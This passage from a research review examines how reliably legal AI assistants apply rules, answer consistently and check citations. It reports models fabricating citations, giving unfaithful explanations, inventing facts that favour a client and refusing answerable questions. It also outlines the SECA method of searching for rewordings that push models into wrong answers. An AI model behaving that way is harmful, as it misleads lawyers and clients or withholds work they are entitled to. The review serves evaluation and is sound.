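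This probe can't show that the rule had no effect inside the model, because the model may represent the rule in numbers that the scale leaves out. It is also unclear whether 13% is small without knowing how far apart compliant and non-compliant cases lie on the scale. The scale may not even measure rule-following. An earlier audit by the same group, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), concluded that such probes detect how risky a case looks in general rather than how it relates to the rule.

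### Could the facts be enough?

If a hospital posted its patients' records online, most people would call it a violation without reading any health privacy law, and a model can do the same. A verdict that stays the same when the rule is deleted may therefore be right. The prompt in the deletion test still asked whether the case complied with "the stated rule" and still required one of two answers, so a model could at best guess which rule was meant.

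The accuracy figures support this explanation. Sadhu and colleagues separated the cases in which no alteration changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict (insensitive) from those in which at least two did (sensitive). With the original rule, the two Llama models were right on about 92% of the insensitive cases and about 80% of the sensitive ones. The insensitive cases were mostly easy. The researchers acknowledge that the case descriptions probably contain clues to the right answer.

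The prompt had a more basic flaw. It included only the first 300 characters of each rule, about 50 words. If the part that decided the case came later, it was missing from the prompt, so deleting the rule removed nothing useful.

In a follow-up, the researchers supplied the whole rule and told the models to quote the most relevant clause before answering. No model improved significantly on the insensitive cases, and Qwen's accuracy fell by 2.8 points. But accuracy was already above 90%, so the models had little room to improve.

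Sensitivity was higher on two other sets of legal questions. On ContractNLI, which asks whether a confidentiality agreement supports a given statement, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.318, about four times its score on the compliance cases. It scored 0.255 on tasks from LegalBench, but its accuracy there was 49.7%, no better than chance. Many of the changes in its LegalBench answers may therefore have been one guess replacing another.

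The study therefore shows that 90% accuracy on a compliance test is weak evidence that a model applied the rule. This matters most to a company whose rule is unusual or has just changed, because a verdict based on what such rules normally require will be wrong. The study doesn't show that models ignore rules.

### Choosing cases that need the rule

To try to exclude the easy cases, Sadhu and colleagues selected, for each model, the "rule-necessary" cases, which it judged correctly with the rule and wrongly without it. They then measured how often the other two alterations changed the verdict in these cases. The "chance" columns give the rate to expect if a model's verdicts before and after the alteration were unrelated.

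| Model | Cases | Changed, rule swapped | Chance | Cases with "must" or "shall" | Changed, rule reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 132 | 78.0% | 66.9% | 42 | 33.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 187 | 73.3% | 72.3% | 53 | 37.7% | 47.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 120 | 75.0% | 66.5% | 36 | 38.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94 | 74.5% | 69.5% | 31 | 51.6% | 55.2% |

The researchers conclude that models track the rule closely when it matters, but the way they chose the cases undermines this conclusion. They included a case only if deleting its rule changed the verdict, so sensitivity to deletion is 100% by construction. High sensitivity to swapping the rule for an unrelated one is nearly guaranteed too. A Reddit policy doesn't help a model work out a hospital's privacy duties, so a model that guessed wrong with no rule will usually guess wrong again. Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly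 exceeded the chance rate.

Reversing the rule is more informative, because the models still have a rule on the right subject. Even on these hand-picked cases, reversal changed only 64 of 162 verdicts (40%). This is consistent with the models responding more to a rule's subject than to what it requires. The samples are small, though, and turning "must" into "must not" doesn't always reverse the correct verdict.

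Only six cases were rule-necessary for all four general-purpose models. That is more than chance would produce, but far fewer than there would be if the need for the rule depended mainly on the case. Many of the cases were probably close calls for one particular model. A better control would select cases by what the law requires, before any model has answered them.

### Changing the rule and the wording on the same cases

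*Cited but Not Consulted*, from the same research group, comes closer to such a control. Its main test uses 30 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers asked whether the facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, then asked the same about Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment. They also reworded the Article 8 question without changing its meaning.

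| Model | Verdict changed, different article | Verdict changed, same question reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.7% | 14.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.7% | 16.7% |

Changing the article affected every model more than changing the wording did, as it should. But rewording should have almost no effect, and its effect was a third to a half as large as that of changing the article. Llama 3.1 8B was the most affected by both changes.

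The figures for the different article have no such obvious target, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. The researchers therefore looked separately at cases where the right answer had to change. In a test on confidentiality agreements, 12 of 30 cases were of this kind, and six models changed their verdicts in 50% to 67% of them. This is better evidence of a real weakness than anything in the rule-necessary control, though 12 cases are very few.

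Neither study tested a closed model such as GPT or Claude, and *Verdict Without the Rule* used models from 2024 that had to answer in one word. Other evidence on whether answers depend on the supplied law is mixed. The altered EU acts led most models to wrong answers, so the supplied text clearly mattered there. But in LawShift, a test on amendments to Chinese criminal law, leading models fell back on the old law from their training, according to *TW-LegalBench* (2026). Perhaps a supplied rule has less influence when the model has already learned a well-known version of it.

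### Nine ways to ask about a trampoline

American judges often interpret a statute or contract by asking how ordinary speakers would understand its words. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, the question was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", which a contractor's insurance covered. Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots what "landscaping" means, reasoning that they learn from an enormous range of everyday writing.

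In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers stay the same when the question is reworded. They gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes and asked nine versions of the same question about each. They asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no" in one version and "no or yes" in another. In others, they asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the customer was, or was not, covered.

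Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same conclusion for all nine versions. GPT-4's answers were not close to random, however. It gave the same answer to all nine versions in only five disputes, but at least seven of its nine answers agreed in 125 of the 138 disputes. Overall, about 18% of its answers differed from its majority answer for the same dispute.

Some of the versions are also confusing for people. "Do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered by the insurance" is a double negative that a careful reader might get wrong. Four versions, three of them with negatives or "disagree", produced 67% of the minority answers. Without those four, the answers were still unanimous in only a third of cases. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the model's first word, so no model could reason before answering. GPT-4 was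 the only commercial model, and many of the others were small or had not been trained to follow instructions.

Despite these limits, the results are a good reason not to treat a single chatbot answer as evidence of what a word means. The researchers warn of "prompt shopping", in which a party tries different wordings until it gets the answer it wants, then shows the court only that answer.

A model can answer consistently without answering well. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes. GPT-4 also made mistakes that seem to come from how a case looks on the surface. In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint, and the policy covered "Escape of Water". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of the people who judged the case did.

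### The same question, asked twenty times

A model may give different answers to the same prompt. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compare this to the conduct of a Virginia judge who lost his job after deciding a child custody matter by tossing a coin.

Researchers took 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. OpenAI's o1 model summarised each case with new names, giving the facts and the best arguments for each side. The researchers then asked each of three other models 20 times per case which party should win. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

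| Model | Unstable questions |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% |

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme can't be sure of the cause, because the companies don't disclose how they run their models. Different servers may do the arithmetic in a slightly different order, and the tiny rounding differences could change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Once one word differs, the rest of the analysis can change too.

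The percentages depend on the number of tries, as they do with repeated attacks. If a model has a 2% chance of giving its less common answer on each try, it will count as unstable on about a third of questions after 20 tries. On many questions, GPT-4o and Gemini gave their less common answer only once or twice, so the chance that a user who asked the same question twice would get different answers is much lower than the percentages in the table.

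These changes are not necessarily errors. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only different weight given to the same arguments. This is understandable on questions that divided experienced judges. But a user who asks once sees a confident argument for one side and can't tell that the next run might favour the other. The models agreed with the court only 46% to 54% of the time, so even a stable answer would have been a poor prediction of the court's decision.

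Because models can be this unstable, a rewording test should also ask the unaltered question twice. The model o1, which reasons before answering, was unstable on 14 of 50 questions, but its temperature was fixed at 1, so the result isn't directly comparable. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Searching for the wording that fails

Average accuracy can hide this instability. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about general facts and mathematics, using rewordings that were not meant to cause mistakes. Accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, because the questions a model began to get wrong were roughly offset by others it began to get right. But for more than a fifth of the questions in one set, some models answered the original wording differently from how they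 usually answered the rewordings. None of the questions came from a legal test.

An attacker can go further and search for a wording that makes the model fail. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) automates this search for multiple-choice questions. One model writes three new wordings of a question, and another rejects any that change its meaning. The program then measures how likely the target model is to choose a particular wrong answer to each remaining version. It keeps the most misleading versions and repeats the process on them for up to 30 rounds.

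The test used 347 questions in 16 subjects, all of which the main target models could answer correctly. International law is the only legal subject. The table gives the share of those questions on which a model chose a wrong option and backed it with a false or unfaithful explanation, both in a single try and at least once in 30 tries.

| Model | Original, one try | Reworded, one try | Original, 30 tries | Reworded, 30 tries |
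|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 24% | 47% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 8% | 7% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 3% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 14% | 2% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 49% | 3% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 1% | 22% | 11% | 22% |

The 30-try figures make the original wording look dangerous for Llama too, so the one-try columns are a better guide to what a user would see. In those columns, the attack made every model worse, though GPT-4o mini and the larger Qwen model barely changed. The samples are small, averaging about 22 questions per subject. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered only 30% of the full set, which leaves perhaps six or seven questions on international law.

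Some of the rewordings may also have changed the question. Two people reviewed a sample of the versions that the checking model had accepted as equivalent, and one rejected 23% and the other 32%. In one published example, "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" became a question about a "historical plant", without the word "wild". Dropping an adjective from a legal question can change the answer, so a test on law would need lawyers to check the rewordings.

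The search also finds the worst wording rather than a typical one. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which trained a model to write misleading paraphrases, found that stronger models made fewer mistakes on any single paraphrase but still often failed on at least one out of five. Its questions, too, were general rather than specific to law.

Sharma and colleagues adapted SECA to questions about a supplied document, which is closer to how a legal research tool works. They changed only the question, not the document. None of their three datasets is legal. The nearest is FailSafeQA, which covers company filings and other long financial documents. The others are ANAH-v2, on general topics, and FaithEval, whose documents are deliberately false.

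| Model | Financial documents | General topics | False documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 25.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.0% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 chat | 16.3% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

These are the shares of originally faithful answers that the adapted version of SECA spoiled. The shares are highest for false documents, but they are also hardest to interpret there, because an answer that departs from a false document may well be true. The financial column is the better comparison for someone reading regulations or contracts. It suggests that an attacker who can try many wordings could spoil between a sixth and a half of those answers, in some cases by turning them into refusals.

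An ordinary user tries one or two wordings and isn't looking for a failure, so the failure rate in everyday use should be much lower. Sharma and colleagues also focused on smaller models without extended reasoning, and they leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

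## Which checks catch unsupported answers, and what do they miss?

A second language model can check whether the cited source supports a legal claim. Given the whole source, a strong model gets about 97% of these checks right. Checking is harder when the model also has to find the source. Checking claim by claim also can't reveal an exception that the answer left out.

### Comparing a claim with the judgment

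Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, based a test called PARCEL on the short notes that American lawyers often add in brackets after a case citation to explain what the court decided or why. A reader who doesn't open the judgment can easily miss an error in such a note.

A language model collected more than 700 of these notes from 85 real briefs, and 180 of them were kept as examples. A model then wrote 849 accurate notes about 85 decisions that the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, issued in 2024 and 2025. Finally, the model turned these into false notes. It had the full decision, so the false notes use the same vocabulary.

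Some of the false notes contradict the decision, and Demir and Canbaz label these claims "refuted". In these, the model reversed the outcome, replaced a name with another from the same decision, changed "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of", or credited the majority's view to a dissenting judge. Other false notes, labelled "not found", add something the decision neither states nor implies, such as a relevant precedent it never cites, an argument the court supposedly declined to address, or the length of a prison sentence. The finished set has 3,396 claims, of which about half are refuted, a quarter not found and a quarter supported.

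Seven models each received the entire decision with one claim at a time and labeled the claim. The false entailment rate is the share of refuted and not-found claims that a model labeled as supported.

| Model | Accuracy | False entailment rate | Refuted claims accepted | Not-found claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 4.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
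| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93% | 6.2% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 9.0% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 19.2% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the refuted claims and 15.4% of the not-found ones. This makes sense because one sentence can disprove a refuted claim, but a model has to check the whole decision to establish that nothing in it supports a claim.

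Without Llama, the 15.4% average falls to 9.9%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gap between the two kinds of claim almost disappears, but that model may have had an advantage because Demir and Canbaz used it to collect the notes from the briefs and probably to write the claims. The label on each claim also comes from the instructions used to write it. Of the finished claims, the researchers describe reading by hand only the 27 that at least six models got wrong.

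The models had the most trouble with claims that mentioned a precedent the decision never cites. They labelled 72% of these correctly on average, and Llama only 24%. An ordinary text search for the precedent's name would catch most of them with very little effort. A search wouldn't help when a claim credits a majority holding to a dissenting judge, because the words are in the document. Even Gemini 3 Flash got 14% of those claims wrong.

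### When the checker knows the law too well

One of the not-found claims describes a case as an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The decision upholds the conviction but identifies the offence only as a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law. Models often accepted the claim anyway, because they had learned what section 600(2)(a) covers.

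Demir and Canbaz count this as an error because the decision doesn't contain the description. Many lawyers would accept the description, since the decision names the statute and the statute supplies the rest. But relying on recalled law is dangerous when the decision departs from the usual rule, or when the law has changed since the model's training. A checker that does so will then approve a claim that is true of the law in general but not of the cited case. It may also make the same mistake as the answering model if both learned the law from similar text.

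### What 15.4% means for a thousand citations

Suppose a law firm checks 1,000 citations, of which 50 have no support in the source and the rest are sound. If the checker performs like the average model in PARCEL, which recognised 97.8% of the supported claims, the results are roughly these:

| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 950 supported citations | 929 | 21 |
| 50 unsupported citations | 8 | 42 |

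The check reduces unsupported citations from 5% to 0.9% of those accepted, but a third of its flags are false alarms. The choice of checker matters as much as the decision to use one. About 2 of the 50 unsupported citations would pass with Gemini 3 Flash as the checker, and about 24 with Llama.

The 8 that pass are hard to find afterwards. Someone who rereads 50 of the 937 accepted citations at random has only about a one in three chance of seeing any of the 8.

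### Finding the source as well

PARCEL gives the checker the right document, whereas Liu and colleagues tested whether a checker could also find it. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them, using the five types described earlier. They added 300 statements of case holdings that language models had written for the study by Dahl and colleagues, 258 of which were wrong. The test used 390 of these 1,300 items.

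One checker is an agent that lists every case, quotation and holding in an excerpt and marks each one as correct, hallucinated or pending. At each step, it can look up a citation in CourtListener (a free database of American judgments), search the web, or search within a judgment it has already found. It then updates the list, and it must stop after 30 steps.

Recall is the share of the errors that the checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. The F1 score combines them:

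F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, the agent running on GPT-5 had a recall of 82.8% and an F1 score of 60.5%. Its precision was 47.6%, so about half of its flags were false alarms. In a later version, Liu and colleagues report slightly higher recall but lower precision for GPT-5, and they add Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8.

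| | GPT-5, May version | GPT-5, later version | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 47.6% | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| Recall, all errors | 82.8% | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| F1 | 60.5% | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Recall, case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall, name and number do not match | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Recall, wrong page | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Recall, wrong quotation | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
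| Recall, case does not support the claim | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Average steps or tool calls per excerpt | 16.9 | 15.3 | 15.4 |

Some of Claude Code's percentages are possible only with the number of test items in the May version, so the first column is probably the fairer comparison. In either column, GPT-5 finds more of the errors. Claude Code misses more than a third of them but wastes less of the reader's time.

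Searching helped. Without tools, GPT-5's recall in the later version was 58.2%. Both agents find nearly all the invented cases, which lawyers can also find with a quick search, but the agents do worse on real cases that don't support the claim they are cited for.

Precision would be lower in real use, because the researchers planted far more errors than a normal brief contains. At the later version's rates, GPT-5 would flag about 280 of the roughly 330 errors in the test excerpts and raise about 400 false alarms. If the errors were ten times rarer and the false alarms stayed the same, about one flag in 15 would be right, and a busy reader might soon start ignoring the flags.

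Checking also takes many steps. GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, even though half of the excerpts cite no more than two cases. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, which accounts for more than a third of the errors it missed, and it often repeated a search that had already failed. The longest brief collected has more than 1,000 citations.

### The law that a checker can't read

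American judgments are public, but no free service has them all. The test excerpts contain 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find, many because they use the private numbering of Westlaw or LexisNexis. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated, treating a missing record as proof that the case was fake, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. In one excerpt, GPT-5 found no record of *Walters v. Benedict College*, then searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the case under the same number.

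About a fifth of the judgments the agents retrieved had no usable text or lacked the page numbers needed to check a reference. Commercial databases have these page numbers, but a search can cost up to $100. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where a free public database covers all the courts and an Ontario tribunal described verification as "a simple search on CanLII".

CourtListener also has no information on whether a cited case is still good law, so a checker that relies on it could approve a real, accurately quoted case that a later court has overruled. PARCEL doesn't test for this either, and neither benchmark covers jurisdiction or fit with the facts.

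### Evidence for the other measures

Researchers have proposed several other ways to catch or prevent unsupported answers, but have tested only some of them on legal questions.

| Measure | Tested on legal material | Untested, or tested only outside law |
|---|---|---|
| Following links between provisions | Korean research-funding rules and US health privacy rules | Case law |
| Checking the premise before answering | Not as a separate step | General questions, with small models |
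| Abstaining | Choosing the right holding for a US case | Long written advice |
| Several checkers voting | Agreement between two models, and three judges grading legal answers | A majority vote on claims like those in PARCEL |
| Human review | Lawyers as graders in studies | How many more errors lawyers catch with a checker's help |

### Following links between provisions

Regulations often refer to other provisions. A statute may leave the conditions to a decree, which leaves the amounts to a ministerial notice. An ordinary search ranks each provision by its similarity to the question, so it may find the statute and miss the notice.

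*Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) describes a system that follows these links. A program reads 12 Korean documents, mostly rules on publicly funded research, and records every cross-reference. It can do this because the drafters use set phrases such as "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree". When someone asks a question, the system searches for relevant articles, adds the articles they link to, and ranks them all against three versions of the question.

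The top ten results included every article needed for the answer in 45.9% of the 231 test questions, compared with 39.0% for a standard search by meaning with a second ranking step. Adding only the links to the standard search raised its share to 43.3%, so the links account for much of the gain.

The results depend heavily on how hard the question is. The system found the relevant provision for 89.6% of the questions that needed only one, but it found all the relevant provisions for only 10.5% of the hardest questions (6 of 57), which combine conditions with references across documents. The best competing system did so for 5 of those 57. On questions about US health privacy rules, which have a flatter structure, ordinary methods already found at least 90% of the relevant provisions.

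The researchers also defined the right set of articles partly by following the same kinds of links, which may favour their method. Even so, its low score on the hard questions is a warning for compliance staff. If the search misses an exception, the answer can agree with every retrieved article and still be wrong, and checking each claim against those articles will not reveal the error.

Ju and Lee also made the model list its claims under the rule each one came from, instead of adding citations to finished text. With their larger Qwen model, the share of citations that were correct rose from 57.0% to 68.0%, while the share of necessary articles it cited fell from 56.3% to 53.6%. They consider this a good trade because they regard an invented citation as worse than a missing one, though that is less obvious when the missing article contains the exception.

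Their main scores also give full credit for citing the right article even if the paragraph is wrong. By that standard, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A) to the veteran instead of Rule 4(a)(1)(B) would count as correct. Attaching a rule to a claim also doesn't prove that the model applied it. Sadhu and colleagues found no significant improvement when they made models quote the relevant clause first.

### Checking the premise first

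An assistant could check a question's premise before answering. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this on questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. When told to check the premise, Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound ones.

Out of 100 such questions, the model would rightly challenge about 18 and wrongly challenge about 43. Wagner got more precise challenges by giving the instruction only when a detector trained on the model's internal activity flagged a possible false premise, but users of commercial chatbots have no access to that activity. The models were small and the questions were general, so a strong model that can search a statute may do much better. The commercial research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested corrected many false premises, but no one prompted them to check the premise as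 a separate step.

Refusing to answer a question doesn't correct the false belief behind it. In one example from Taranukhin and Shwartz, a user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the same-sex marriage case, and the system replies that it can't discuss Supreme Court opinions without a citation. The reply contains nothing false, but it fails under their grading scheme because the user still wrongly believes that she dissented. The scheme is a proposal for grading such replies and doesn't measure how often they occur.

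### What abstention costs

*Commit or Abstain?* tested whether models reject all the options when none is correct. Each of its 5,314 questions gives a passage from an American judgment that cites a case, and asks which of five holdings the court cited that case for. In 1,670 questions, the test replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six generative language models picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions.

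The study also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding on 30.1% of the questions that had no correct option. But it also abstained on 26.2% of the questions that had a correct option, while none of the text-writing models abstained on more than 8% of them.

Requiring two models to agree gave a better balance. On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash cited a wrong holding in 18.4% of questions. When the system accepted its answer only if a decision model chose the same option, that fell to 9.4%, and the share of correct answers barely changed. But unnecessary reviews, in which a person has to check a question even though the right holding was among the options, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

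Whether this is worthwhile depends on k, the cost of a wrong citation relative to an unnecessary review:

total cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

With these figures, requiring agreement is better whenever k is above about 1.1. k is usually far higher, since a wrong citation can lead to sanctions and an unnecessary review takes a few minutes. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person for review and reduces wrong citations to about 2% or less.

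These rates come from a test in which almost a third of the questions had no correct option and the text-writing models used little or no reasoning. Choosing from a list is also easier to control than writing advice. Still, the test is the most direct evidence on abstention and legal authority, and its models were current in October.

*MARO* (2026) measured the downside of abstention in written answers about Korean policy reports, which are not legal sources. One system refused all ten unanswerable questions, but also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. In about half of those 18 or 19 refusals, it had retrieved at least some of the relevant evidence, so its strict instruction to refuse was probably the cause. Another system mostly hedged on the unanswerable questions. Whether it looks cautious or careless depends on whether hedges count as abstentions or answers, so a test should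 report hedges separately.

### Letting several checkers vote

If three checkers each accept 15.4% of unsupported claims and their errors are independent, a majority of them will accept only 6.4%:

3 × 0.154² × (1 − 0.154) + 0.154³ = 0.064

In the example of 1,000 citations, about 3 of the 50 unsupported citations would then pass, instead of 8. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) proves a general version of this result for judges that are better than random. The proof assumes that the judges vote independently.

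The PARCEL results cast doubt on that assumption. At least four of the seven models were wrong on 158 claims, or 4.65% of the total. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on only about 4 claims. A vote that needed four correct models would therefore have been wrong more often than Gemini 3 Flash alone, which was wrong on about 3%, so adding weak checkers to a strong one can make the result worse. Demir and Canbaz nevertheless suggest majority voting, because all seven models were wrong on only 8 claims.

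A different voting rule may suit legal work better. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) compared four ways of combining models that grade legal answers. The best one used a majority vote among three models, but marked a statement as incorrect if any one of them did. This rule should miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms.

### What is left for people to check

Courts expect lawyers to read every authority they cite, whatever tool found it, so a checker can help a lawyer decide what to read first but can't replace the reading. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

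People miss errors too, including the old typos that GPT-5 found in the citation test. One brief cites "Plyer v. Doe" instead of *Plyler v. Doe*. Another quotes a court as writing "so theoretical and broad" when the court wrote "so abstract and sweeping".

None of these studies measured how many errors lawyers catch with and without a checker's help. The main argument for human review is that someone still has to decide what the programs leave out: whether a later case changes the rule, whether an exception applies, and whether the client has mentioned the fact that matters.

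### A procedure for testing a legal assistant

The following steps combine the tests that revealed the clearest failures. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

1. Before running the assistant, have a lawyer write the questions and the expected answers, including the controlling text, jurisdiction, date and exceptions. Claude Opus 4.8 earned most of the points on legal research questions but answered fewer than half of them fully correctly.
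2. Ask every unaltered question several times and use the results as the control. GPT-4o sometimes contradicted itself when asked the same question 20 times.
3. Pair each false-premise question with a similar one whose premise is true. The assistant should correct the first and simply answer the second, unlike Llama 2, which also denied that real cases existed.
4. Dispute some correct answers and some wrong ones, then present the same dispute from the other side. Kimi K2.6 filled gaps in a client's story with facts that helped the client.
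5. Change a deadline, a "may" or a decisive fact, and check that the answer changes. Separately, reword the question and check that the answer stays the same. Several models did about as well on compliance cases after researchers deleted the rule.
6. Remove the governing provision from the documents, then put it back. Count answers given without it and refusals given with it, because models fail in both directions.
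7. Include questions that depend on several linked provisions, and check whether the search found them all. Even the system built to follow such links usually missed some on the hardest questions.
8. If a program checks the citations, plant some known errors and measure its misses and false alarms. Have a lawyer read a sample of the citations it accepts, and check that each authority is still in force.
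9. Record the model version and repeat the test after every update, because GPT-5.1 fabricated citations more often than an older GPT-4o model did.
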